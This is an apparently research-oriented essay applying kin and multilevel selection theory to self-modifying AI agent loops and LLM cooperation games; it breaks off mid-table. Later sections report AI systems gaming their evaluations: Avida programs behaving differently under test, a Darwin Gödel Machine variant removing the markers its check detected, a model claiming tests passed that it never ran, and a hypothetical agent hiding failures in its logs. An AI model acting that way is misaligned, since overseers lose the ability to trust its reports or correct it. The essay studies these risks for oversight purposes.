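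The equivalence between kin selection and multilevel selection has limits even for people who accept it. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) points out that it holds only when group fitness means the average fitness of the members, so it doesn't cover teams that compete by producing daughter teams. Multilevel selection also requires every individual to belong to exactly one group. It couldn't describe an agent that worked for three teams at once, whereas a kin selection analysis could still include the agent's effects on each partner. The paper recommends using both approaches, because kin selection is better suited to finding where evolution will end up and multilevel selection to studying the process as it happens.

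### The dissent

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson (an entomologist, not the David Sloan Wilson of the haystack debate) attacked inclusive fitness, the theory behind kin selection, in *Nature*. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recalls that Wilson had once been among the theory's main proponents, and that 137 researchers signed one of the replies to the paper.

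Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", while their critics said that it holds very widely. According to an analysis by Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha, described in Elisabeth Lloyd's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the two sides were discussing different versions of the rule. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked a version in which the cost and benefit are fixed payoffs, which needs strong assumptions, such as weak selection and payoffs that add up. Their critics defended a general version, which needs almost no assumptions because the cost and benefit are averages calculated by regression from what happens in the population.

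A later exchange made the biological disagreement look smaller. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, accused their critics of distorting the 2010 paper. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, replied that the paper's defenders now claimed only that, once relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve sterile workers. Queller et al. regarded this as obvious from Hamilton's rule.

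The mathematical objection is harder to dismiss. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) argues that the rule can fail if cooperating makes a difference only when enough others cooperate too. Suppose two agents share a job that succeeds only if both do their part. Doing its part leaves an agent with one fewer offspring, and success gives each agent three more. Relatedness is 0.2. If 10 percent of agents cooperate, a cooperator meets another cooperator 28 percent of the time and loses 0.16 offspring on average. If half cooperate, it meets another cooperator 60 percent of the time and gains 0.8. Cooperation therefore dies out when rare and spreads when common, although the payoffs and relatedness are the same. The rule cannot produce both results with a fixed cost and benefit.

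The general version does give both answers, because it recalculates the cost and benefit each time. With 10 percent cooperators, the regression gives a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.7. With 50 percent, it gives a cost of −0.5 and a benefit of 1.5, so the cost has become a gain although the job hasn't changed. Van Veelen calls this reverse engineering. Gardner replies that the regression describes the action of selection correctly however poorly a straight line fits, and that the purpose of the Price equation is to define selection, not to predict it. If so, an overseer can't use the equation to predict whether a few cooperative agents will spread, and would need to know how the job works.

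Few studies reject the equivalence outright. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of group selection models and found that 68 discussed the equivalence. Twelve accepted it without qualification and three rejected it. The other 53 held that it depended on the case, or that two models could match mathematically and still explain different things. One researcher did all the classifying, but the margin is large. Related disputes continue. In November 2026, Wild and West defended inclusive fitness against a proposed replacement in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*.

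### A team effect where teams do nothing

If two accounts give the same total, it is a mistake to read the parts of either one as causes, as a second pair of teams shows. Team A has eight skilled agents and two unskilled ones, and Team B has two skilled and eight unskilled. In either team, a skilled agent leaves two offspring and an unskilled one leaves one. The skilled share rises from 10 in 20 to 20 in 30, a gain of 0.167.

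Team A averages 1.8 offspring per agent, which is 1.2 times the overall mean, and Team B averages 1.2, which is 0.8 times the mean. The Price split therefore gives a between-team term of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.060 and a within-team term of 0.107. More than a third of the change appears to come from selection between teams, although the agents would have left as many offspring without teams. Okasha calls such effects cross-level by-products. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) discusses an older example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which groups differ in height but only an individual's own height affects its fitness.

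Contextual analysis, a method from the social sciences, was designed to separate the two influences. It fits each agent's number of offspring to an equation with two slopes:

offspring = constant + β₁ × own trait + β₂ × team's average trait

For the skilled agents, the best fit is 1 + own trait, so β₂ is zero and the team has no effect. For the cooperators and cheats, the best fit is 1 − own trait + 5 × team average, which is the rule that generated the example. The table converts each method's results into changes in the share of cooperators or skilled agents.

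| Method and component | Cooperators and cheats | Skilled and unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Price split, between teams | +0.120 | +0.060 |
| Price split, within teams | −0.053 | +0.107 |
| Contextual analysis, team average | +0.150 | 0 |
| Contextual analysis, own trait | −0.083 | +0.167 |
| Kin selection, teammates' traits | +0.108 | 0 |
| Kin selection, own trait | −0.042 | +0.167 |
| Total change (before rounding) | +0.067 | +0.167 |

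### Where contextual analysis goes wrong

Contextual analysis can also find a team effect when all teams reproduce equally. Suppose the program gives each team 15 places in the next generation, and skilled agents still leave twice as many offspring as their unskilled teammates. The between-team term in the Price split is zero. Contextual analysis gives a negative team effect of −0.063, because a skilled agent competes for places with seven other skilled agents in Team A but only one in Team B. The team affects the agent's success, but many people would not call this selection between teams. How much multilevel selection biologists find in the field therefore depends partly on their method.

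Teams of identical copies cause a different problem, because each agent's trait value equals the team average and no regression can separate the effects of the two. Bourrat says contextual analysis can handle by-products like the one in Sober's example, but it can do so only if individuals differ within groups, and in that example they don't. An overseer who fills each team with copies of one agent would have to move some agents into other teams to find out whether the team matters.

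Okasha also noticed that the method uses a team average that includes the agent itself, which is odd because an agent can't be part of its own surroundings. Using the average of its teammates instead fixes this and gives the kin selection figures in the table. Okasha thought the Price split might work better for genes that gain at the expense of others in the same organism, such as the mouse genes in Lewontin's example, but Eugene Earnshaw argued in 2015 that contextual analysis can handle those too.

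No regression can establish causes by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* quotes a warning about this from Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth, who brought contextual analysis into the study of selection. For example, if teams with many skilled agents also ran on faster machines, the regression's estimate of the effect of team skill would wrongly include the effect of the hardware.

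### Okasha's causal reading

Okasha asks what causes the differences in fitness. He uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the skilled agents, an arrow runs from each agent's skill to its own offspring, and the team's output is only the sum of its members' outputs. For the cooperators, arrows also run from each agent's behaviour to its teammates' offspring. Two methods can agree on the total change while only one matches the causal graph. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) notes that Okasha and Jun Otsuka have extended a causal interpretation of the Price equation, using formal methods for working out the effects of an intervention.

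Okasha argues that selection between teams need not be selection among their members, even though a team consists only of its members. On his view, a team's success depends entirely on facts about its members, but these need not be differences in the members' own fitness. A team might leave more daughter teams because its members divide the work well, even if each member leaves the same number of offspring.

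Bourrat thinks this reply fails in the long run because groups of limited size must grow at the same rate as their members, as with the bacterial mats. Whether we count success in agents or in teams is then partly a matter of convention, like measuring a journey in miles or kilometres. This doesn't hold for a team that can grow without limit, because it could fill an archive with copies of its members without ever producing a daughter team.

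### What Bourrat treats as fact

In his book *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat argues that some levels are real and not only ways of speaking, and his 2024 paper proposes a way to find them. The method is to measure a trait in an individual living alone and again in its group, and to attribute the difference to the group. Woodlice, for example, resist drying out better in a cluster than alone.

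An agent that passes 50 tests alone and 60 with its team would have an individual component of 50 and a team component of 10. Selection acts at the team level to the extent that agents with a larger team component leave more offspring. The skilled agents perform equally well anywhere, so their team component is zero and the false team effect disappears. This method suits software better than woodlice because a program can run the same agent alone and in a team any number of times. It is less useful for traits that exist only in a group, such as covering for a teammate.

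Bourrat's argument for preferring his method is less convincing than the method itself. He thinks that selection at one level should be able to change without a change at the other. In a four-agent example, he lowers one agent's trait value while keeping its number of offspring the same, and the strength of team selection under contextual analysis rises from 0.25 to 0.85. In a similar example, his method changes only the strength of individual selection, from 0.6 to 0.3. But keeping the number of offspring fixed breaks the rule that linked it to the trait, so it is unsurprising that a regression gives a different rule.

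### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd thinks that much of the dispute comes from the phrase "unit of selection", which can stand for four separate questions:

- What is copied? (the replicator)
- What interacts with its surroundings as a whole, so that some copies do better than others? (the interactor)
- What benefits in the long run? (the beneficiary)
- What has the adaptations that result? (the manifestor of adaptation)

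The last question is ambiguous in another way, because "adaptation" can mean any trait that selection has made common, or only a trait that selection has shaped to do a job well. When dark moths became more common in polluted areas, their dark color was an adaptation only in the first sense, because dark moths already existed. The beaks of Darwin's finches, which selection reshaped over many generations to suit particular seeds, were adaptations in both senses.

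These distinctions make the 1960s dispute over group selection easier to understand. Williams and Maynard Smith denied that groups have adaptations that benefit the group, whereas many later researchers claimed only that groups are interactors. By 1985 Williams accepted that selection among populations must play some role in evolution, but still thought it unimportant for adaptation. In 1987 Maynard Smith wrote that he had long been bewildered by David Sloan Wilson's use of "group selection" for a model in which groups did not evolve as separate units.

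The four questions have different answers for the variant that hides its failed tests. The loop copies the agent's whole scaffold, but the edit to the reporting code can also spread on its own if agents can borrow code from other lineages. The interactor is whatever the evaluator scores as a whole, which in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a single agent.

The long-run beneficiary is the edit, which survives in later variants after the agent that first carried it has dropped out of the archive. The overseer is not the answer to any of Lloyd's questions, because they concern what selection preserves rather than whom it serves.

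Whether the agent has an adaptation for deception depends on what "adaptation" means. A routine that deletes lines containing "error" and happens to raise the score is an adaptation only in the weaker sense, like the moths' dark coloring. If later edits refined the routine until it hid only the failures that the evaluator never rechecks, it would also be an adaptation in the stronger sense. An overseer should worry more about the refined routine, because it would show that selection had shaped the deception over many generations.

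### Changing what the program scores

An overseer can work out what would change if the program scored agents singly, by lineage or by team without settling any of this. The between-team term, though misleading, is useful here. If the program gave every agent its team's average number of offspring, the skilled share would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, and that gain of 0.06 equals the between-team term. Under individual scoring, the skilled share rises to 0.67. The cooperators' share, by contrast, rises more under team averages (to 0.62) than under the original rule (to 0.57). Grouping agents by ancestor instead of by team gives the same kind of forecast for scoring by lineage.

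Such forecasts hold for one generation and assume that the agents behave as before. Over a longer run, the agents' edits would change in response to the new rule, so the overseer would have to test it by starting several runs under each rule from the same archive, with the same model and computing budget. The overseer would then use an outside record of test results to count the variants that hide failures. If the rules consistently led to different counts, the choice of what to score would matter for that trait, whatever biologists called the process.

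An overseer who has only the records of a finished run could use the family-tree method of Moreno and colleagues to look for conflict between levels, provided the archive is large enough. The method compares each edit's descendants with those of other edits from the same period, so that older edits don't look better just because they have had more time to spread. The overseer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the agent or the team is the true individual.

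## Whether cheats within a team outrun selection between teams

When an overseer copies whole teams, selection between teams has to remove cheats faster than they spread within each team. Sceptics of group selection expect this to fail, while supporters think a well-designed program can make it succeed. Biologists have measured these opposing effects in living cells, and since 2024 several research groups have seen cooperation persist or collapse in populations of language models.

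### Defective mitochondria in yeast

A yeast cell contains many copies of its mitochondrial genome. Some copies have defects that stop the cell from respiring, yet they multiply faster inside the cell than intact copies do. A defective genome is therefore a cheat, and the cell is its team. In an experiment published in 2002, biologists built yeast strains with both kinds of genome in each cell and grew them in populations of different sizes. The inability to respire evolved only in small populations.

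The defective genomes could outgrow intact ones inside cells in populations of any size. But selection between cells was weaker in small populations, where chance had more influence on which cells left descendants. The biologists also followed mitochondrial mutations that give resistance to an antibiotic. These did not tend to become more or less common under any conditions, so a small population does not let every mitochondrial mutation spread.

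The relevant size was the number of cells, which corresponds to the number of teams in an archive, not the number of agents in a team.

Cheats don't always win inside the cell, either. Later research on yeast found that some defective genomes disappeared from mixed populations faster than their low numbers and the cells' slow growth could explain, which suggests selection against them within cells. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* (2020) describes a way to measure selection at each level, using a cheating mitochondrial genome in worms. The researchers tracked the genome's share from parent to offspring in isolated lineages, where hosts did not compete, then let hosts compete and measured how much its share changed because of the harm it did to them. An overseer could likewise run some teams without rivals to see how fast cheats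 spread, then compare teams that have few cheats with teams that have many.

### Breeding whole communities of microbes

Someone who breeds communities of microbes faces a similar contest. Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, simulated 100 communities of two species, Helpers and Manufacturers. Helpers digest farm waste and release a by-product that Manufacturers need. Each Manufacturer diverts a fraction of its potential growth to making a product the breeder wants, such as a drug, and uses the rest to multiply. Each community starts with no more than about 100 cells and doubles about six times. The breeder then ranks the communities by how much product they made and splits the best ones into new communities. Half of the mutations that affect the fraction diverted reduce it to zero, which creates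 cheats.

A community makes the most product when its Manufacturers divert 41 percent of their potential growth to making it. A cheat then grows 1.7 times as fast as a cooperator. If one of 60 Manufacturers in a new community is a cheat, its descendants will make up 23 percent of the Manufacturers after the cooperators have doubled six times, and 85 percent after twelve.

Xie and colleagues found that cheats took over every community if the communities grew for many generations between rounds of selection. The same happened if the communities started with many cells, because a larger founding group is more likely to include a cheat.

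When the breeder chose communities at random, production fell to zero. Choosing the best communities prevented this but barely raised production, partly because of cheats and partly because of chance. A breeder who uses a pipette to start a community with 100 cells may transfer anywhere from 70 to 130. Communities that happened to start with more cells, or with more Helpers, made more product, but their daughters did not inherit these advantages. In one cycle, the Manufacturers in the winning community had started out putting less into making product than those in most other communities.

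Production rose almost to its maximum when the breeder used a cell sorter to give each new community fixed amounts of both species. Breeding from the ten best communities, with ten daughters each, also helped somewhat because it gave good but unlucky communities a chance, but breeding from only the best two did not help.

Selection between communities could also restrain the Helpers. In some runs, Helpers could evolve to grow faster than Manufacturers, and they did so when selection between communities was ineffective, nearly driving the Manufacturers extinct. Effective selection kept the Helpers growing far more slowly than they could have, because communities in which they grew too fast made little product.

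Real communities have often responded less well. *Steering ecological-evolutionary dynamics to improve artificial selection of microbial communities* (Xie and Shou, 2021) describes an attempt to breed marine microbes to break down chitin, a material in crab shells, more effectively. The attempt failed until the researchers began adjusting the growing time to stop unwanted species from taking over. *Artificially selecting microbial communities* (2019), a commentary on the earlier simulations, adds that natural communities contain orders of magnitude more than two species.

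### A balance for each round of selection

Xie and Shou measure the heritability of a community's performance by how closely daughters follow their parents. If parents that differ by 10 points have daughters that differ by 2, heritability is 0.2. This gives a rough balance for one round of team selection:

change in average performance = h × S − L

Here *S* is the chosen teams' lead over the average team, *h* is heritability, and *L* is the performance that teams lose as cheats spread before the next round. Suppose the chosen teams score 10 points above average and cheats lower performance by 3 points per round. With a heritability of 0.2, daughter teams keep 2 points of the lead, so performance falls by 1 point per round. With a heritability of 0.5, they keep 5 points, so performance rises by 2 points per round.

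How far cheats outrun selection between teams depends on whether they can multiply inside a team. Muir bred from either all the hens in a family or none of them, so a hen that bullied her cage-mates had little chance to outbreed them. A program could go further and copy every agent in a chosen team exactly once into each daughter team. Cheats would then become more common within a team only through edits, unless members could start extra copies of themselves or borrow one another's code.

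| Quantity | What favours cheats | Counterpart in a loop that copies teams |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of a team | Many founders, so almost every team includes a cheat | How many separately evolved agents supply code to a new team |
| Time between rounds | Many generations inside the team | How often members copy or edit themselves before the program compares teams |
| Number of teams | Few teams, so luck decides which ones reproduce | How many teams the archive holds |
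| Mixing | Members move between teams, or the breeder pools the chosen teams | Whether teams exchange agents or code |
| Heritability | Scores depend mostly on luck | How noisy the tests are, and how closely daughter teams resemble their parents |

The Traulsen–Nowak condition, by comparison, covers only the size and number of teams.

### Language models that play in pairs

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an early experiment with language models, which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes published in 2024. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the donor gives up. The six most successful agents survived each generation, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o.

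Selection among individual agents should have favoured those that kept more than they gave. But agents could see how a potential recipient had treated others, and the Claude populations developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders. It is unclear how much selection contributed to this. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that new agents might have tended to write more cooperative strategies regardless of which agents survived. Choosing survivors at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their control, would have tested this.

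In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated evolution among the strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. Each simulated population had twelve agents, four of each kind. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each new copy replaced another agent, until only one kind remained.

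Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2 and 27 percent of the 500 runs in each combination, although they made up a third of the starting population. Even when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents won at most 65 percent of runs.

Cheats gained almost nothing within a pair because the cooperative strategies stopped cooperating when their partner exploited them. In a match of 1,000 rounds, two cooperators could each earn 3 points per round. With the default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.079 points per round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.074. An aggressive agent therefore beat its partner by only 0.005 points per round and earned almost 2 points per round less than it would have by cooperating.

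This protection depends on agents reading one another's moves correctly. When the simulation reversed 10 percent of moves at random, aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations. If they also started as the majority, they won 52 to 77 percent of runs.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Retaliation is less precise in a larger group, because it also hurts members who cooperated. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users whose agents ran strategies written in advance by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. The models were prompted to write both "Collective" strategies, which put the group first, and "Selfish" ones. After each generation of games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and tended to copy that peer's model and attitude (Collective or Selfish) if the peer had earned more.

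There were three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and divides the total equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. In the common-pool game, a shared stock regrows only if players limit their harvest. The table gives the averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 percent for the highest.

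| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The paper suggests that group selection preserved cooperation in groups of 4 because chance more often fills a small group entirely with Collective agents. One of its tests casts doubt on the role of chance. When each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which reduces the effect of chance, the share of Collective agents stayed at 40 percent in the public goods game and fell only from 56 to 54 percent in the common-pool game.

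Group size also changes how much a player loses by contributing. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Agents that always contributed would still decline at both sizes. With these payoffs, they spread only if more than half of the variance lies between groups, and in random groups of 4, about a quarter does.

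Two other features of the simulation probably helped. Players saw how many others had contributed in the previous round, so a single defector was much easier to notice in a group of 4 than in a group of 64, where one defection barely changed the count. Selection was also weak, because a user had a 50 percent chance of copying an equally successful peer and at most a 73 percent chance of copying a more successful one. Less successful strategies could therefore persist. With stronger selection, the share of Collective agents generally fell.

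The labels also do not always match how the agents behave. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, stronger selection reduced the share of Collective agents, but welfare rose because more users adopted Gemini. In small groups, Gemini's supposedly selfish strategies harvested with enough restraint to keep the stock healthy.

### When all competitors sit at one table

The result of the next experiment depended on whether agents competed only with members of their own group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a group and gave each 40 units. In each of ten rounds, an agent contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability *p*. An equal share of the target was 20 units, or 2 per round.

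The researchers tested Qwen3-235B, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They recorded what each model earned at tables with different mixes of two models, then used those earnings to simulate agents that imitate more successful ones. When the population was a single table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its tablemates. At *p* = 0.9, tables reached the target in 47 percent of games under this kind of selection, compared with 76 percent when the researchers chose a model at random.

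Everyone at a table faces the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less has more left. Qwen3-235B typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If one agent does this while the other five contribute exactly their share, the pool reaches 118, 2 units short of the target. At *p* = 0.9, that agent has a one-in-ten chance of keeping its 22 units, an expected payoff of 2.2, while the others expect 2.0. If it had contributed the last 2 units, it would have secured 20 for itself, but would have had no more than the others.

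Fair-sharers do better than the skipper once the population is slightly larger. With seven agents, each fair-sharer's five tablemates are drawn at random from the other six, so it avoids the skipper one time in six and then keeps 20 units. Its expected payoff is 5.0, more than twice the skipper's. The full calculation, which uses the measured payoffs and many mixes of agents, gives a similar result. At moderate and high risk, the favoured model changed from Qwen3-235B to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite once the population reached seven or eight agents.

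That result depends on the settings, since the favoured model changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidates. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also contributed its fair share when the risk was zero and contributing could benefit nobody, so selection had favoured a fixed habit that happened to suit the higher risks. Agents that contributed exactly their share left no surplus to cover a cheat's shortfall. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of Claude or Grok agents, which contributed more than their share, could cover the shortfall.

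### Why the results differ

All of these experiments copied single agents or strategies. Groups affected what their members earned, but no group produced new groups, so the results show how cheats fare when whole teams aren't copied. Huynh and colleagues mention a more direct comparison, which Luis Celiktemel and others published in June 2026. In it, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. This agrees with what breeders have found in animals, and it means the collapse in groups of 64 is a poor guide to what would happen if a program copied whole teams.

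Without selection on teams, cooperation lasted where cheating quickly became unprofitable. In pairs, a cheat's victim is its only partner and can retaliate directly. In the donor game, reputations had a similar effect. Punishment can also protect cooperation in larger groups, but only while it continues. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten rule-following agents that shared a renewable resource. Cooperation faded after punishment stopped in round 15.

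Which agents interact also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026), 50 GPT-4o agents on networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while their prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

An overseer also cannot safely estimate how a team of 10 will behave from results for teams of 4 and 64. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can amplify individual biases or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not change steadily with group size.

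### Agents that can rewrite their strategies

The simulations with 512 users drew on a library of strategies that did not grow. Selection could make a strategy more common, but no cheat could study why it had lost and return with a better version. Self-modifying agents could, and results from one of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts suggest that this might make aggressive strategies more successful. Under that prompt, each model criticised and rewrote its strategies before the simulated evolution began. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the aggressive strategies' average payoff from 61 to 91 percent of the cooperative ones'. Aggressive agents then won 23 percent of runs instead of 2 percent, and 59 percent instead of 12 percent when they started as the majority.

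Rewriting did not always help cheats this much. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the payoff gap also narrowed, but cooperative agents won 70 percent of runs instead of 53. A single round of rewriting is weak evidence about what happens over hundreds of edits, each of which responds to the opponents that earlier edits produced.

In a self-modification loop, the editing step could also matter more than the competition between cheats and cooperators. The simulated users changed model or attitude at random only 0.25 percent of the time, whereas directed edits might turn cooperators into cheats, or the reverse, far more often. Current loops also stop far too early to reach anything like the outcome of 2,000 generations, so how fast cheats spread matters more than whether they would eventually win.

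The games also fix rules that self-modifying agents might be able to change. Players in the 512-user simulation could not communicate or identify one another, but real agents may be able to read a teammate's code and refuse to work with a cheat before it does any harm. They may also be able to falsify the records that retaliation depends on. In the public goods game, the program counts contributions correctly and shows every player the total. But a coding agent that could edit its team's log might skip its share of the testing and record the tests as done. Teammates that retaliate only against visible cheating would then keep cooperating with it.

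## Whether the agents that score best are the ones overseers want

A coding agent that records tests it never ran would mislead its overseer as well as its teammates. The variant that hides its failures is hypothetical, but researchers have seen real programs evolve to raise their scores in ways nobody wanted, including in a self-modification loop. Other studies have found that agents became less safe as they learned to work better, although most of those agents changed without selection among variants.

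### Programs that played dead

The computer scientist Charles Ofria works with Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs much like Tierra. Programs that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes what happened when Ofria tried to stop the programs' copying speed from improving.

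Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and gains in copying speed would have obscured the effect. So he made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's speed in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest.

Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. A mutant that copied itself quickly in the population therefore seemed not to copy itself at all in the test.

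Ofria next tested programs on the same random mix of inputs that they met in the population. This helped, but speeds still rose, because programs now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then use the task to copy itself faster. It faced the test once, when the mutation arose, but had the advantage in every later generation. With 10 percent more copies per generation, a lineage would make up for the 50 percent risk within eight generations.

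He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent. As the population ran, he removed any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so programs could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test.

A mutation that slowed a program only under test conditions helped it survive and so became common, even though none of these programs had any concept of a test.

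Lehman and colleagues report similar results from GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. In one case, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. The scores no longer measured correctness, and the deletion gave that candidate no advantage in selection.

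### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with one coding agent built on a frozen language model. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. A run lasts 80 iterations, and each produces one new agent.

The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, however low its score, and the program discards the rest. In the run on SWE-bench Verified, only 51 percent of new agents passed this first hurdle. Scores matter when the program chooses parents. Every archived agent without a perfect score can become a parent, with a probability proportional to

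weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor is 0.50 for an agent that solves half the tasks and 0.047 for one that solves a fifth, so the better agent starts with about ten times the weight. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.050, almost the same as that of the weaker agent with none.

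This rule rewards a false score more than weighting in proportion to score would. The variant that omits 10 failures, and so reports 56 percent instead of 50, would have 27 percent more weight than an honest variant with the same number of children, compared with 11 percent more under proportional weighting. But each working child it produced would reduce its weight, which would slow its takeover.

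The reasoning model proposes each edit from the log of a failed task. It is also given the hidden tests that decide whether an agent has solved that task, so it could propose an edit that hard-codes the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Each child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents in the SWE-bench run attempt a further 140. Agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

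### What self-modification and the archive added

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the loop mattered by removing them one at a time. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so better agents never used their skill to improve others. Another version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
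|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit made all later edits harder, whereas the full version could return to earlier agents. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored worse than their parents. Self-modification also seems to have helped, but the full run cost about twice as much as either the version without self-modification or the version without the archive, so extra computing may explain part of the gain.

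On these benchmarks, the agents that scored higher were mostly the ones an overseer would want. The agents evolved tools for viewing particular lines and replacing particular strings, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The best agent from the SWE-bench run was never tested on Polyglot tasks during that run, but it solved 28.9 percent of them, twice the starting agent's share. When Zhang and colleagues gave both agents a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0 percent.

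The Polyglot gains were less reliable. On the full benchmark, the best agent's score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 percent, while the starting agent's hardly changed. Picking the best of many noisy scores often produces such a drop, even without gaming. When either of two Claude models replaced the model used in the run, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point.

### The variant that defeated its check

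Zhang and colleagues also used the loop to try to fix a fault in the language model. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result as plain text without using the tool. In one example it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so the researchers could detect when the model was imitating the log by looking for markers in the model's own text. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding imitation and using tools properly, averaged over three tasks. The researchers hid the checking code while the agents edited themselves, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

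After 150 iterations, variant 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits because it had stopped writing the markers that the check looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them. It still had the fault, but the check could no longer detect it. A loop that returned its top scorer would have returned this variant.

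The researchers traced the cause using the lineage record, which linked variant 114 to its parent and preserved the code change between them. The change replaced the lines that wrote the markers with lines that recorded the same information in another format. The agents could edit the logging code but not the archive, so the variant could not erase this history. Somebody still had to read the change and understand what it did to the check.

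This is the closest real case to the variant that hides its failures, but it shows how an exploit arises rather than how it spreads. The main experiments barred agents with perfect scores from becoming parents. If the same rule applied here, variant 114 could not have had children.

### Agents that became less safe as they learned

An agent can also drift from what its overseer wants without tampering with any check. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. They compared some of these agents' refusal rates before and after the change, using requests to write harmful software.

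In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. In the workflow experiment, a search program tried 20 revisions of the steps an agent followed on programming exercises, and the researchers kept the best performer. They then added a short instruction to each changed agent, telling the memory agent to treat its memories only as references and the workflow agent to pay attention to safety.

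| | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
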